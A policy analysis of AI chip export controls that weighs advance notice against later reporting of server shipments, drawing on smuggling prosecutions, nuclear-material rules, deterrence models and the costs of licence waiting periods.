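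The NRC agreed with the idea, and its staff had drafted a rule by December 2022. In March 2024 the commissioners said they were "unable to reach a decision", and the agency abandoned the rule the next month, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). GAO had recorded no further action by March 2026. The NRC has also delayed making licences harder to forge. It planned to resume testing QR codes and similar features in the summer of 2026 and to finish in early 2027. More than four years after investigators bought radioactive material with forged papers, sellers apparently still do not have to check with the authority before selling the same quantity.

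The tests also show the danger of applying a threshold to each sale separately. Each purchase was category 3, so none triggered the stricter controls, but several together could reach category 2. A chip smuggler could similarly order 90 servers from each of several distributors, keeping every order below CNAS's threshold of 100. CNAS's three-month total would not reveal this, because it adds up transfers by owner rather than by buyer.

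### Servers are not radioactive

The nuclear system depends on knowing who is supposed to report. The NRC and the 40 states that issue licences on its behalf oversee about 80,000 category 1 and 2 quantities of radioactive material, and every lawful holder has a licence number. In most of the world, nobody needs a licence to own an AI server. The nearest equivalent is BIS's list of approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates. A seller can check a buyer against such a list in minutes, but this one covers only a small part of the market.

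AI chips are also far more numerous. CNAS's median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, more than all the category 1 and 2 quantities of radioactive material in the United States. Registering servers instead of chips would be more manageable, since 140,000 chips would fit in about 17,500 eight-chip servers, but a register would still have to cover the far larger legal trade.

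Most nuclear transit notices exist because the cargo is dangerous on the road. The NRC does not require its usual telephone calls for spent fuel that stays on one site and does not travel on a public highway. A lorry full of servers needs protection from theft, but it cannot contaminate a city, so a governor has no reason to plan for it. These notices are therefore poor evidence that governments need to hear about every chip shipment in advance. The IAEA's notice is a better precedent. Officials could use a few days before dispatch to confirm that the serial numbers in the filing match the servers in the crates, which would make later checks more reliable. Seals would be less useful, because the buyer has to open the crates to use the servers.

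The more important difference is who diverts the goods. Escorts and matched reports work best when both the sender and the receiver are honest and the threat comes from an outsider or a disloyal employee. In chip smuggling, the buyer is often part of the scheme. A shell company in Malaysia would confirm that 50 servers had arrived, because the confirmation would help hide their later diversion. Matched reports would expose chips lost on the way and buyers that never existed, but a buyer that lies about its plans could still file reports that match.

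Governments would then have to check the servers again after delivery. With suitable software, officials could ping the chips remotely, whereas someone has to inspect a caesium capsule in person.

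## What can a government stop with notice, and what without it?

American agents can detain AI chips in a New Jersey warehouse within days of a tip. Once the chips have left the country, the agents need help from a carrier or a foreign government, and once the chips are in China, they can do almost nothing. Advance notice therefore reaches officials while their powers are strongest. But in the smuggling cases that American prosecutors brought in 2025 and 2026, officials had some filings before the goods left, and those filings were false. A longer notice period would have helped only if somebody had the time and knowledge to recognize the false filings.

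### Powers before and after departure

The table lists the main American powers in the order in which officials could use them on a shipment.

| Stage | Power | What officials need | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before departure | Object, or demand a licence application | Word of the sale, and a legal ground | Up to 25 days for chips under the NAC procedure |
| Before departure | Attach conditions | A licence to attach them to | As long as the licence review |
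| Before departure | Detain the goods | The right address, and agents who get there in time | Three days in one 2025 case |
| In transit | Order the carrier to return or unload the goods | Reasonable grounds, and a carrier that still has the goods | Hours to give the order, days or weeks to carry it out |
| Abroad | Ask a foreign government to seize the goods | An offence under local law, and a willing government | No fixed time |
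| Abroad | Ban the buyer from further supply | Evidence against a named company | Possibly days for an emergency order, longer for a lasting ban |
| Abroad | Prosecute | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a defendant within reach | Often a year or more |

Demanding a licence application is the easiest of these, because the seller still has the goods and BIS only has to send a message. But BIS has to know about the sale, and it used to hear nothing about most chips going to Southeast Asia until the customs filing. That changed with the November 2026 licence rule, which covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as Morrison Foerster explain. Unless the buyer is American-owned, the seller now has to wait for a licence, so officials no longer have to spot a bad sale to these countries in time to object. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026),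 the new restrictions will hurt Chinese companies that train their models in data centres there.

A government also needs a licensing requirement to impose conditions on a sale. BIS's January 2026 policy on sales to China requires independent testing in the United States and screening of buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Sellers accept such terms because they can't make the sale otherwise. After delivery, officials can only threaten to refuse the next sale.

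While chips are in transit, BIS or customs can order the carrier to return them, or to unload and hold them. Section 758.8 of the EAR gives officials this power if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules or is about to. The power is more useful against a container ship, which takes weeks to cross the Pacific, than against a cargo plane, which takes about a day. It no longer helps once the buyer has collected the chips. BIS can then ask a foreign buyer to send them back, but its main leverage is the threat to cut off future supplies.

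A foreign government usually needs a reason under its own law to seize chips. Singapore arrested three men suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million and prosecuted them for fraud, for allegedly lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers, according to CNAS. In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and alleged that 74 of 130 servers had entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). So even where local authorities are willing to act, more than half of a batch may already be out of their reach. In China, domestic law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate, according to CNAS.

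BIS can also ban a company from receiving American goods. An emergency denial order can take effect before the company has a hearing and initially lasts up to 180 days. A listing on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign companies, lasts indefinitely but requires a vote by several agencies. Either ban can stop the next shipment, unless the people behind the company set up a new company to receive it. Prosecutors say ALX Solutions, an alleged smuggling business in California, was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips ALX sold.

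Prosecution is the slowest response. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty 319 days after his first shipment left for Singapore. Courts can imprison people and confiscate money, which may discourage others, but a conviction does not bring back servers that are already in China.

### Four batches of chips

Hsu's case was part of Operation Gatekeeper. He and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty.

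In the larger case, described in the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025, ostensibly for its own use, and sent many of them on to China. They charged a manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, its co-founder Wally Liaw and an outside broker, Willy Sun. Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the manager remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

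The table gives dates for four batches. Investigators may have known more, and known it earlier, than they have made public. (A baseboard is a circuit board that holds up to eight chips.)

| Batch | Purchase | Movement | First known official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 baseboards (Gatekeeper) | October 2024 | Left for Singapore on 25 November 2024, then went to Hong Kong | 24 February 2025, against a later batch |
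| 32 baseboards (Gatekeeper) | Deposit on 17 January 2025 | Got as far as Atlanta | Detention there on 24 February 2025 |
| $30.3 million of equipment in New Jersey (Gatekeeper) | Unclear | Still in the warehouse | Tip on 10 May 2025, detention on 13 May |
| $510 million of servers (Super Micro) | Orders during 2024 and 2025 | Went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 | Commerce Department inspection in December 2025 |

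If Hsu had filed honest paperwork for the first 60 baseboards, a notice 10, 25 or 30 days before the chips left would have reached BIS on 15 November, 31 October or 26 October. With 30 days' notice, Hsu would have had to file in the same month he bought them. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the goods on 12 November, so with 25 or 30 days' notice BIS could have acted before he saw them.

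A report five days after departure would have reached BIS on 30 November. By then the chips had quite possibly left Singapore, because they were travelling by air and the same courier took them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong, as The Wire China reports. A report after 60 days would have arrived on 24 January 2025, much too late to stop the 60 baseboards but a month before Hsu tried to ship the next 32.

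Smugglers tend to reuse a route that works, so a late report on one batch can give early warning of the next. The proposed CNAS reporting rule would not have required a report in Hsu's case, however, because even with the Atlanta batch the total was only 92 assemblies, below the threshold.

Hsu paid his deposit for the Atlanta batch 38 days before agents stopped the shipment, so he could have given 30 days' notice without delaying it. Agents had no notice, but the shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to CyberScoop, which gave them something to act on. It's not clear whether the paperwork first drew their attention or only justified the detention. A report due five days after departure could not have replaced a notice, because the chips could have been in Asia by then.

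Agents found the New Jersey equipment through a tip. According to *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement against Gong, agents then learned on 10 May that pallets of Nvidia chips were waiting in a warehouse. An undercover agent visited on 12 May and saw workers disguising them, and BIS took the chips away the next day. Three days was enough because somebody had supplied the address. Without it, agents could have had 30 days' notice of a shipment of "adapters" and no reason to inspect it.

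The dates in the Super Micro case are further apart. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in the few weeks to mid-May 2025. Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August and counted 2,107 servers, but the defendants had allegedly set out non-working copies for the audit. Commerce inspectors arrived in December, about seven months after the servers had gone, and were allegedly deceived in the same way. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

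Reports on the final move to China would have been due by about 20 May under a five-day rule and by mid-July under a 60-day rule, both before the August audit. But the buyer would have had to confess to smuggling to file them, so neither deadline would probably have helped. Reports on the earlier sales might have been more useful. If Super Micro had reported each delivery within 60 days, BIS would have seen a single company in Southeast Asia accumulating an extraordinary number of servers. The $510 million was about a fifth of what the company bought over two years. If inspectors had visited after the first few hundred million dollars of sales, they might have stopped a good part of the rest.

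### Export declarations

US exporters or their agents must already file a declaration, called Electronic Export Information, for nearly all goods worth $2,500 or more and for anything that needs an export licence. Knowingly filing false information, or knowingly failing to file, is a federal crime.

For most goods, the exporter must file at least 24 hours before a ship is loaded, two hours before a plane takes off, or one hour before a lorry reaches the border. Two hours is enough time for customs software to flag a shipment and an officer to hold it, but not enough to investigate a buyer in Singapore.

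Some exporters may file their declaration after the goods have left. The declaration began mainly as a source of trade statistics, for which a week's delay matters little. When filing went electronic in the 1990s, the Census Bureau let approved companies send nothing before departure and file the full declaration up to ten working days later. This suited large manufacturers that shipped all day and often didn't know final quantities until the lorry was full.

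After the attacks of September 2001, customs and other security agencies wanted to screen outgoing cargo, so they needed to know about shipments before they left. In August 2003 the Census Bureau stopped admitting new companies to the late-filing scheme. Existing members could still use it, but in 2014 the bureau cut their deadline to five calendar days. Exporters generally can't use the scheme for goods that need a BIS licence. The government therefore allowed companies it had already vetted to file late for ordinary goods, but required early filing from everyone else and for anything sensitive.

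This history supports advance notice, but the Gatekeeper filings show that a declaration does little by itself. From 12 March 2025, a shipping company in New York filed declarations for "adapters" going to Canada and said the goods needed no licence. Agents now believe that at least some of these shipments contained Nvidia chips. The filings continued for 59 days before the tip, and agents searched the export records for them only afterwards. The declarations then helped by leading agents to the supposed exporter, a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. But officials had used the advance filings as after-the-fact reports, because nobody had a reason to read them earlier.

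### Why would a smuggler file?

The main objection to advance notice is that a smuggler who files truthfully invites a refusal, so he will either file nothing or falsely name a respectable buyer. If he names a false buyer, extending the waiting period from 10 days to 30 only gives officials more time to study the same false notice, and it delays honest sellers just as long. Even a true notice may be useless, because the buyer may decide to resell the chips a year later.

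Recent cases give this objection a good deal of support. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, a California businessman, over servers worth more than $300 million. He allegedly used false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). In another Los Angeles case, EconoTimes reports, the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore appeared valid when they left. Prosecutors acknowledge that those destinations needed no licence at the time, so an official who checked the forms would have found a lawful sale.

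The Super Micro case is the hardest to judge. The company's compliance staff had the contracts and the customer's documents, and carried out an inspection. If they believed the buyer was genuine, a government reviewer who had only a form would probably have believed it too.

However, a smuggler rarely handles a shipment alone. A sale also involves manufacturers, distributors, carriers and the data centre meant to receive the chips, and most of them are honest. If they have to file too, the smuggler's account has to match theirs. Hsu told Lenovo, which sold him the chips, that the Atlanta batch was for an AI company in Thailand. If Lenovo had been required to tell BIS who the intended user was, an official could have asked the Thai company whether it was expecting 32 baseboards.

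Advance notice only works if the duty to give it applies to an honest party. For the first batch, Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, so Lenovo would have seen an ordinary domestic sale with no export to report. The logistics company that stored chips for the New Jersey group received orders that typically gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. A carrier can't report contents it doesn't know about, so a notice rule would also have to require a proper description of the goods before a carrier accepts them.

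Requiring a notice for every AI chip export would also help agents at the port, who at present need some evidence that a server is going somewhere forbidden. An officer who opened a crate and found servers could check for a matching notice number and detain them if there wasn't one, without having to prove where they were going. Smugglers would also find it harder to get detained chips released, because it is easier to invent a customer afterwards than to produce a notice dated before the shipment. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox 2025), the BIS statement against Yuan, alleges that his group worked on a false account of the detained chips' destination in the hope that BIS would release them. But an officer still has to open the crate, and has no obvious reason to do so if the smuggler has declared a shipment of adapters.

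A quick check would have exposed many of the lies. Hsu's company, Hao Global, had been inactive for ten years when it began buying millions of dollars' worth of chips, operating out of a vacant office suite. In a Florida case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a deal, according to prosecutors. ALX allegedly named freight forwarders, whose business is to move goods for other people, as the final users of advanced chips. An official who received notices from these companies might well have asked questions. However, the people in these cases were caught, so they were probably clumsier than smugglers in general, and other smugglers would respond to a notice rule by preparing better front companies.

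The objection is right that officials can't rely on the form alone, but it overstates how convincing the typical lie is. Notice would probably have worked well against Hsu and much less well against the Super Micro scheme, where prosecutors say people inside the manufacturer were helping the buyer. The best clue there was the volume of sales, which reports after delivery would have revealed almost as well as notice.

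The November 2026 licence rule gives the government more power over the routes that several of these groups used, but it exempts American-owned buyers. A front similar to Hao Global, which was a Texas company, could claim to be equipping its own data centre in Singapore, and officials would then depend on the exporter's report to find out.

### What reviewers need

If BIS received notice of 2,000 servers going to a little-known company in Malaysia, a reviewer would want to know who owns the company, what it has bought before and whether it has anywhere to put the servers. The last question is often the easiest to answer. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 of them need around 20 megawatts before cooling. A site with that much power is hard to fake, and the reviewer can easily ask the local electricity company about it. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS's May 2025 guidance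 already treats insufficient power, cooling or space as a sign of possible diversion.

An export control officer may still have to visit the buyer. CNAS counted six such officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025, and reported that BIS had only two in-house Mandarin speakers as of May 2024. With six officers, BIS could visit a few suspicious buyers during a 25-day wait but could not make visits routine. One advantage of visiting before the sale, rather than inspecting later, is that the officer looks for a working data centre with room for the servers, which costs far more to fake than a warehouse full of boxes.

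Reviewers also need secret information, since company registers rarely reveal that a buyer works for someone in China. The computer notices of 1998 worked partly because the agencies reading them had their own knowledge of Chinese buyers. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) argues that cooperation between BIS and the intelligence agencies is too ad hoc, and proposes placing intelligence staff alongside BIS's lawyers and engineers. BIS would also need more secure rooms and classified workstations, because officials who can't open a classified report at work are unlikely to consult it before the twenty-fifth day.

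Congress raised BIS's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, from $191 million by CNAS's figure to about $235 million, and earmarked several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement. But according to The Wire China, BIS has steadily lost staff since the start of 2025, including two officials who worked on Chinese technology and whom the administration reportedly forced out. New recruits will take time to learn which trading companies are fronts.

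Tips may be the cheapest source of information. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS study, told The Wire China that whoever reported the New Jersey chips did so "out of the goodness of their heart", and he favours a bill that would pay people for such information. Rewards would also make advance notices more useful, because if an employee reports that a company is a front, officials can check its pending notices the same day to see what it is about to ship and from where.

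## Which timing deters diversion better?

Advance notice deters diversion better than a later report if officials act on it, because a diverter then risks losing the chips as well as being punished. If nobody acts on the notices, they deter little more than reports do. A shell company that plans to buy servers and disappear has little to fear except losing the shipment. Prompt reports may work just as well on a manufacturer that expects to be in business in ten years, because penalties are a much greater threat to it. No study has measured either effect for AI chips, so the argument rests on theory and on evidence from house purchases, share options and mergers.

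### What a diverter can expect to make

A simple model needs five quantities:

- G is what the diverter gains if the chips arrive.
- L is what the diverter loses if officials block the shipment first, such as a deposit or the goods themselves.
- F is the cost of punishment later, including fines, lost business and prison, all expressed in money.
- q is the chance that officials block the shipment.
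- r is the chance that they punish the diverter later.

Under advance notice, the diverter's expected payoff is (1 − q)G − qL − rF. Under after-the-fact reporting, q is close to zero because the chips have already gone, so the payoff is roughly G − rF.

The table uses illustrative values of G = 10, L = 5 and F = 20, in millions of dollars, because nobody knows the real ones.

| Situation | q | r | Expected payoff |
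|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact report, or a notice nobody acts on | 0 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Notice, and officials block three shipments in ten | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Notice, and officials block just over half | 0.53 | 0.1 | About 0 |
| Report that helps officials punish half of diverters | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Notice and better enforcement together | 0.3 | 0.275 | 0 |

With a 30% chance of losing the shipment, a diverter would still expect to make $3.5 million and would probably go ahead. Under the 1998 computer rule, officials stopped only 4.4% of the sales exporters reported in advance. If BIS blocked diverters' shipments at that rate, the expected payoff would fall from $8 million to about $7.3 million. The chance of being blocked should be higher for diverters than for the average seller, but diverters also lie on their forms, which makes them harder to catch. A longer waiting period lowers the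 payoff only if it helps officials block more shipments.

F also matters a great deal. Suppose a shell company has $1 million in the bank and its directors live where American prosecutors can't reach them, so F is 1. If it gains $10 million from diversion, even certain punishment would leave it $9 million better off, and officials would have to block about two thirds of such shipments to make diversion unprofitable. For a manufacturer that could lose $1 billion in future sales, a 1% chance of punishment is enough to cancel the same gain.

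The model leaves out some benefits of notice. A blocked shipment may give investigators a suspect, which raises r as well as q. Deterrence also depends on the diverter's own estimate of these chances. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority makes a similar point about companies, which hold back if they believe the authority is more likely to act against them. One well-publicised seizure might therefore deter more diverters than several that nobody hears about.

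### Rules before the act and liability after it

Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law. A government can require a factory to install safety equipment, or make it pay if somebody gets hurt. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) set out four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Advance notice of a chip transfer resembles the safety requirement if officials can refuse the transfer. A report afterwards mainly supports liability, with prosecutors taking the place of injured people who sue.

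A buyer knows its own plans better than any official does, but it won't disclose them if it intends to send the chips to China. An honest manufacturer may know less than the intelligence agencies about who controls the buyer. If the manufacturer doesn't know about a risk, the threat of a penalty can't do much to stop it from making the sale, but an objection beforehand can.

Shell companies undermine deterrence mainly because they may be unable to pay large fines. In theory, a government can make up for a low chance of punishment with a bigger penalty. If it catches one diverter in ten, a $100 million fine would cancel a $10 million gain on average. But a company with $1 million can pay only $1 million. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) lists several remedies for this problem, including criminal liability, minimum assets for anyone engaging in the activity, and liability for people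 who have some control over the wrongdoer. BIS could similarly require a buyer to own a working data centre, or hold a distributor responsible for customers it failed to check.

Shell companies can also escape punishment by disappearing. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) compares such cases to protecting a reservoir, where a fence may be the best answer if the police would struggle to catch polluters.

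The cost of running each system depends on how many people it covers. Liability costs money mainly when something goes wrong, while officials have to apply a rule to everybody. Fencing a reservoir is cheap, but, as Shavell points out, putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be absurd. By the same reasoning, advance notice is likely to be cheaper to run for large sales by a few manufacturers than for thousands of small resales.

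These considerations favour advance notice for shell companies. The case is weaker for large, established sellers, which can pay fines and can't easily disappear. But the people who work for such a seller may not share its interest in avoiding legal trouble, as the Super Micro charges suggest.

Using both methods is often better than choosing one. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell assumed that companies create different amounts of risk and that the regulator knows only the average. A single standard is then too strict for safe companies and too lenient for dangerous ones. Liability partly corrects this, because dangerous companies expect to pay more in damages and so take extra care. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability. But if companies have very few assets, or are very unlikely to face a lawsuit,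 liability adds nothing and the regulator must rely on the standard alone. By the same reasoning, BIS could be less strict with a manufacturer that fears later penalties, but should not relax its rules for a shell company in the hope of punishing it afterwards.

Later research supports combining the two for other reasons. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that uncertainty makes negligence lawsuits inefficient on their own, and that rules that apply before the act can correct this. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion for harms, such as death, that money can only partly compensate for. The harm governments fear from diverted chips is probably of this kind, since a fine would not undo a weapons programme.

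A filing rule can also make punishment more effective against people with limited means. Shavell's 2003 work gives the example of an act that earns someone $50 and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If the government punishes only the harm, the person needs at least $500 in assets to be deterred, because he faces the penalty only one time in ten. If it always punishes the act itself, $50 in assets is enough. A fine for a false or missing filing works this way, because BIS can impose it without proving that the chips reached China. The advantage is smaller if officials rarely notice false or missing filings.

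### How a record deters

A report filed after a transfer comes too late to stop it, but it can leave a diverter afraid of being caught for years. If a server turned up in Shenzhen in 2029, inspectors could still trace it to its last reported owner. They could also detect diversion by looking for missing chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a set of proposals for managing advanced AI, describes inspectors comparing the chips in a data centre with its declared inventory. The diverter would have to worry about every inspection and chance discovery until the time limit for prosecution ran out.

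Such a record could help because r seems to be low now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls do not themselves provide a way to detect diversion after a sale. According to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking chips over mobile networks, investigators have had to reconstruct diversions from shipping and payment records months or years later. In one California case, the alleged exports began in October 2022 and continued until July 2025, a month before prosecutors brought charges. Investigators might have found the pattern sooner if serial numbers and named owners had already been on file.

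Reports also contain signed statements that prosecutors can prove false, which is one way they may deter better than notices. If a notice gives a Thai company as the intended user and the chips go elsewhere, the seller can claim that the plan changed. If a report states that the Thai company received 50 servers on 3 March, and it didn't, the seller has far fewer excuses. Prosecutors would still have to show that the seller knew the statement was false, but they might not have to trace the servers all the way to China.

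However, somebody has to file the report. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that people will report their own wrongdoing only if the penalty for reporting is no greater than the expected penalty for keeping quiet. With F at $20 million and r at 0.1, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is $2 million, so a diverter won't confess if confessing would cost more than that. For an honest seller, filing costs only the paperwork. If a report costs $100 to prepare and BIS would notice one missing report in 100, any fine above $10,000 gives the seller a reason to file. Most reports would therefore come from honest sellers, which lets officials concentrate on missing reports. Kaplow and Shavell's result also suggests a lighter penalty for a seller that discovers a diversion it was partly to blame for and promptly admits it.

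Evidence from house purchases shows that a record may achieve little if nobody uses it. In March 2016 FinCEN, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, began requiring title insurers in Manhattan and Miami-Dade to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. It later added more areas and lowered the price threshold to $300,000. ProMarket (2018) described an enormous drop in such purchases, and Hundtofte and Rantala, who studied the requirement, estimated the drop at about 70%.

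In *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022) used the same property records over a longer period but found no lasting effect on the number, value or share of these purchases. They believe the earlier study misidentified which buyers were companies. Buyers didn't even seem to be avoiding the rule, since sales did not cluster just below the reporting threshold the way they do just below the threshold for a New York property tax.

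Many companies that buy houses for cash have nothing to hide, so a fall in criminal purchases could be too small to show up in the totals. Collin and colleagues considered this explanation but thought weak enforcement was more likely. They found no seizures or criminal investigations that officials had publicly linked to the reports. In the model, this would mean that r had not changed. A register of AI chips could fail in the same way if BIS collected serial numbers but had nobody to compare them with what inspectors found.

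### Why a short deadline deters more

A report due within days should deter diversion more than one due in two months, because carriers may still have their delivery records and the shell company may still have money in its account.

A short deadline also limits how much a diverter can ship before officials receive a report. Suppose a diverter ships one batch on the first of every month, starting in January, and makes $10 million on each. With a five-day deadline, the first report is due on 6 January, after one batch. With a 60-day deadline, it is due on 2 March, after three batches and $30 million. If the diverter doesn't file, officials can start asking about the missing report on those dates, but only if they know about the sale from another source.

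The best evidence on deadlines comes from share options. An option lets an executive buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants it. A dishonest company can pick an earlier day when the price was low and pretend it granted the option then. Before August 2002, executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant, so a grant made in early January could go unreported for more than 13 months. The US Securities and Exchange Commission then cut the deadline to two business days.

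*What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated* (Heron and Lie, 2009) examined 39,888 grants from 1996 to 2005. If companies had chosen the dates honestly, shares should have done better in the month after the grant than in the month before it for about half of the grants. They did so for 57%, which implies that companies had manipulated about 14% of the grants. The table shows the estimates for unscheduled grants at the market price, the grants that offered the most opportunity and reward for cheating.

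| Grants | Share manipulated |
|---|---|
| Before the two-day deadline | 23.0% |
| After the two-day deadline | 10.0% |
| After it, filed on time | 7.0% |
| After it, filed late | 19.9% |

For grants that executives reported within one day, the estimate was only 0.3%. Heron and Lie also found, in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (2006), that the suspicious pattern in share prices tended to be stronger the longer executives took to report.

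Some of the improvement may have come from closer scrutiny of executives after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Heron and Lie replied that the scrutiny would not explain the gap between prompt and late filers. But late filers chose to be late, some probably because they were backdating, so the gap doesn't show how much cheating the deadline prevented.

The lesson for chips is also limited, because backdating requires hindsight, while a smuggler can invent a buyer before the chips leave. A short deadline would mainly prevent lies that depend on waiting, such as choosing whom to name as the user after seeing whether agents detain the shipment. The average deadline in CNAS's draft, about a month and a half, would leave plenty of time for this.

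According to the University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options*, nearly a quarter of executives missed the two-day deadline and about 10% filed more than a month late, even though they faced legal sanctions. Small foreign chip resellers would probably do worse. If honest sellers are often late, a late report gives investigators little reason to suspect anyone, so BIS would have to enforce a short deadline even against harmless delays.

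### Do companies drop doubtful deals when they must announce them?

Requiring advance notice probably deters some mergers. Wollmann found that competitors merged more often once their deals no longer needed notice. A 2007 survey of British lawyers found that for every merger the authorities blocked or modified, companies abandoned or altered at least five others, according to VoxEU, an economics website. But British companies did not have to notify the authorities of ordinary mergers, so the survey is better evidence that companies fear intervention than that they fear filing a notice.

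No study has measured whether requiring advance notice or later reporting leads sellers to drop doubtful AI chip deals. Measuring this would be hard with current data, because estimates of smuggling are so uncertain that even a halving might go undetected. BIS also introduced the NAC notice alongside wider restrictions, so their effects are difficult to separate.

A reporting threshold would give researchers a better test. If BIS adopted CNAS's threshold of 100 servers, researchers could check whether an unusual number of exporters shipped 95 or 100 in a three-month period. A cluster there would suggest that some sellers feared the reports enough to avoid them, though it would also mean that their sales went unreported.

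## How much do waiting periods slow legitimate sales?

A 25-day wait costs an honest seller almost nothing if the factory is still building the servers, and perhaps 3% of the servers' value if they are ready to ship. The bigger danger is that the wait lasts much longer than 25 days. BIS took an average of 62 days to process licence applications in 2025, and more than half of the exporters in one survey reported average waits of over 180 days. A small team could review notices of large shipments, but requiring a notice for every server would produce more notices than BIS could review.

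### When the wait starts

Suppose a seller must hold $50 million worth of finished servers for 25 days. If capital costs 10% a year, the wait costs $50 million × 10% × 25/365, or about $0.34 million. If the servers also lose 30% of their value each year, that adds about $1.0 million. Together, these costs equal 2.7% of the price.

Both rates are assumptions, and changing either by one percentage point a year adds or removes about $34,000. The depreciation rate matters more and is harder to estimate. Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) that American data centres were already retiring Nvidia's H200, which suggests that chips age quickly. But older chips can hold their value for longer in a shortage.

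The table applies the same rates to longer waits.

| Wait for finished servers worth $50 million | Cost of capital | Lost value | Total as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | $0.34 million | $1.0 million | 2.7% |
| 62 days | $0.85 million | $2.5 million | 6.8% |
| 180 days | $2.5 million | $7.4 million | 20% |
| 210 days | $2.9 million | $8.6 million | 23% |

At the assumed rates, a wait of seven and a half months would cost about as much as the 25% fee the US government attached to H200 sales to China in January 2026 (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*).

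Most of this cost disappears if the seller files the notice when it takes the order. Suppose a buyer orders the servers on 1 March, the factory needs twelve weeks, and BIS registers the notice the same day. BIS's answer is due on 26 March and the servers are ready on 24 May, so the notice does not delay delivery. Even a 62-day review would finish in time, on 2 May. A 180-day review would run until 28 August and leave the finished servers in a warehouse for 96 days, at a cost of about $5.3 million.

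Large orders of new chips probably have enough lead time to absorb a waiting period. Tang and Tran note that H200 shipments depend partly on capacity that sellers book long in advance, such as advanced packaging (the step that joins a chip to its memory). An early refusal also does less damage, because the seller can usually find another customer for a standard chip before it is finished. A chip designed for one restricted market, as Nvidia's H20 was for China, is harder to sell elsewhere.

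Some steps can't start until the chips are made, such as the laboratory testing that BIS's January 2026 policy requires before each shipment to China. The exporter can apply for the licence while the factory is still making the chips, as long as it promises to send the test certificate later.

### Transfers that can't be planned

A wait would do the most harm to transfers that nobody can arrange weeks ahead, most clearly those of replacement parts. IAPS's fee estimate implies a price of roughly $30,000 a chip, or $240,000 for the chips in an eight-chip server. If a failed server stopped a cluster worth $24 million for 25 days, the idle time would cost about $660,000 at the same rates, nearly three times as much as the failed chips. Operators can often use spares or work around a failure, so the typical loss would be smaller. American rules already make some allowance for repairs. When BIS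 (2025) rewrote its chip controls that January, it kept the licence exception for servicing and replacement parts as one of the few available for advanced chips going to restricted countries.

Waiting periods also disrupt resale on the spot market, where brokers normally expect to deliver within days of quoting a price. With a 25-day wait, either the buyer or the seller has to bear the risk that the price changes, and some buyers will go to a broker whose stock is already in the destination country.

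In an insolvency, the administrator may not know who the buyer is until an auction closes, so the waiting period can't begin until then. During that period, the administrator keeps paying for rent and security, and the creditors wait for their money.

A delay would be hardest to justify for urgent moves between a company's own sites. CNAS's draft covers such moves but requires only that the company report them afterward. If a government required a 25-day wait instead, a company with a flooded data centre would have to break the law or lose its servers.

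### How long BIS takes

BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives the average processing time for licence applications as 62 days in 2025, up from 60 in 2024 and 38 in fiscal 2023. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, around 20% fewer than in fiscal 2023.

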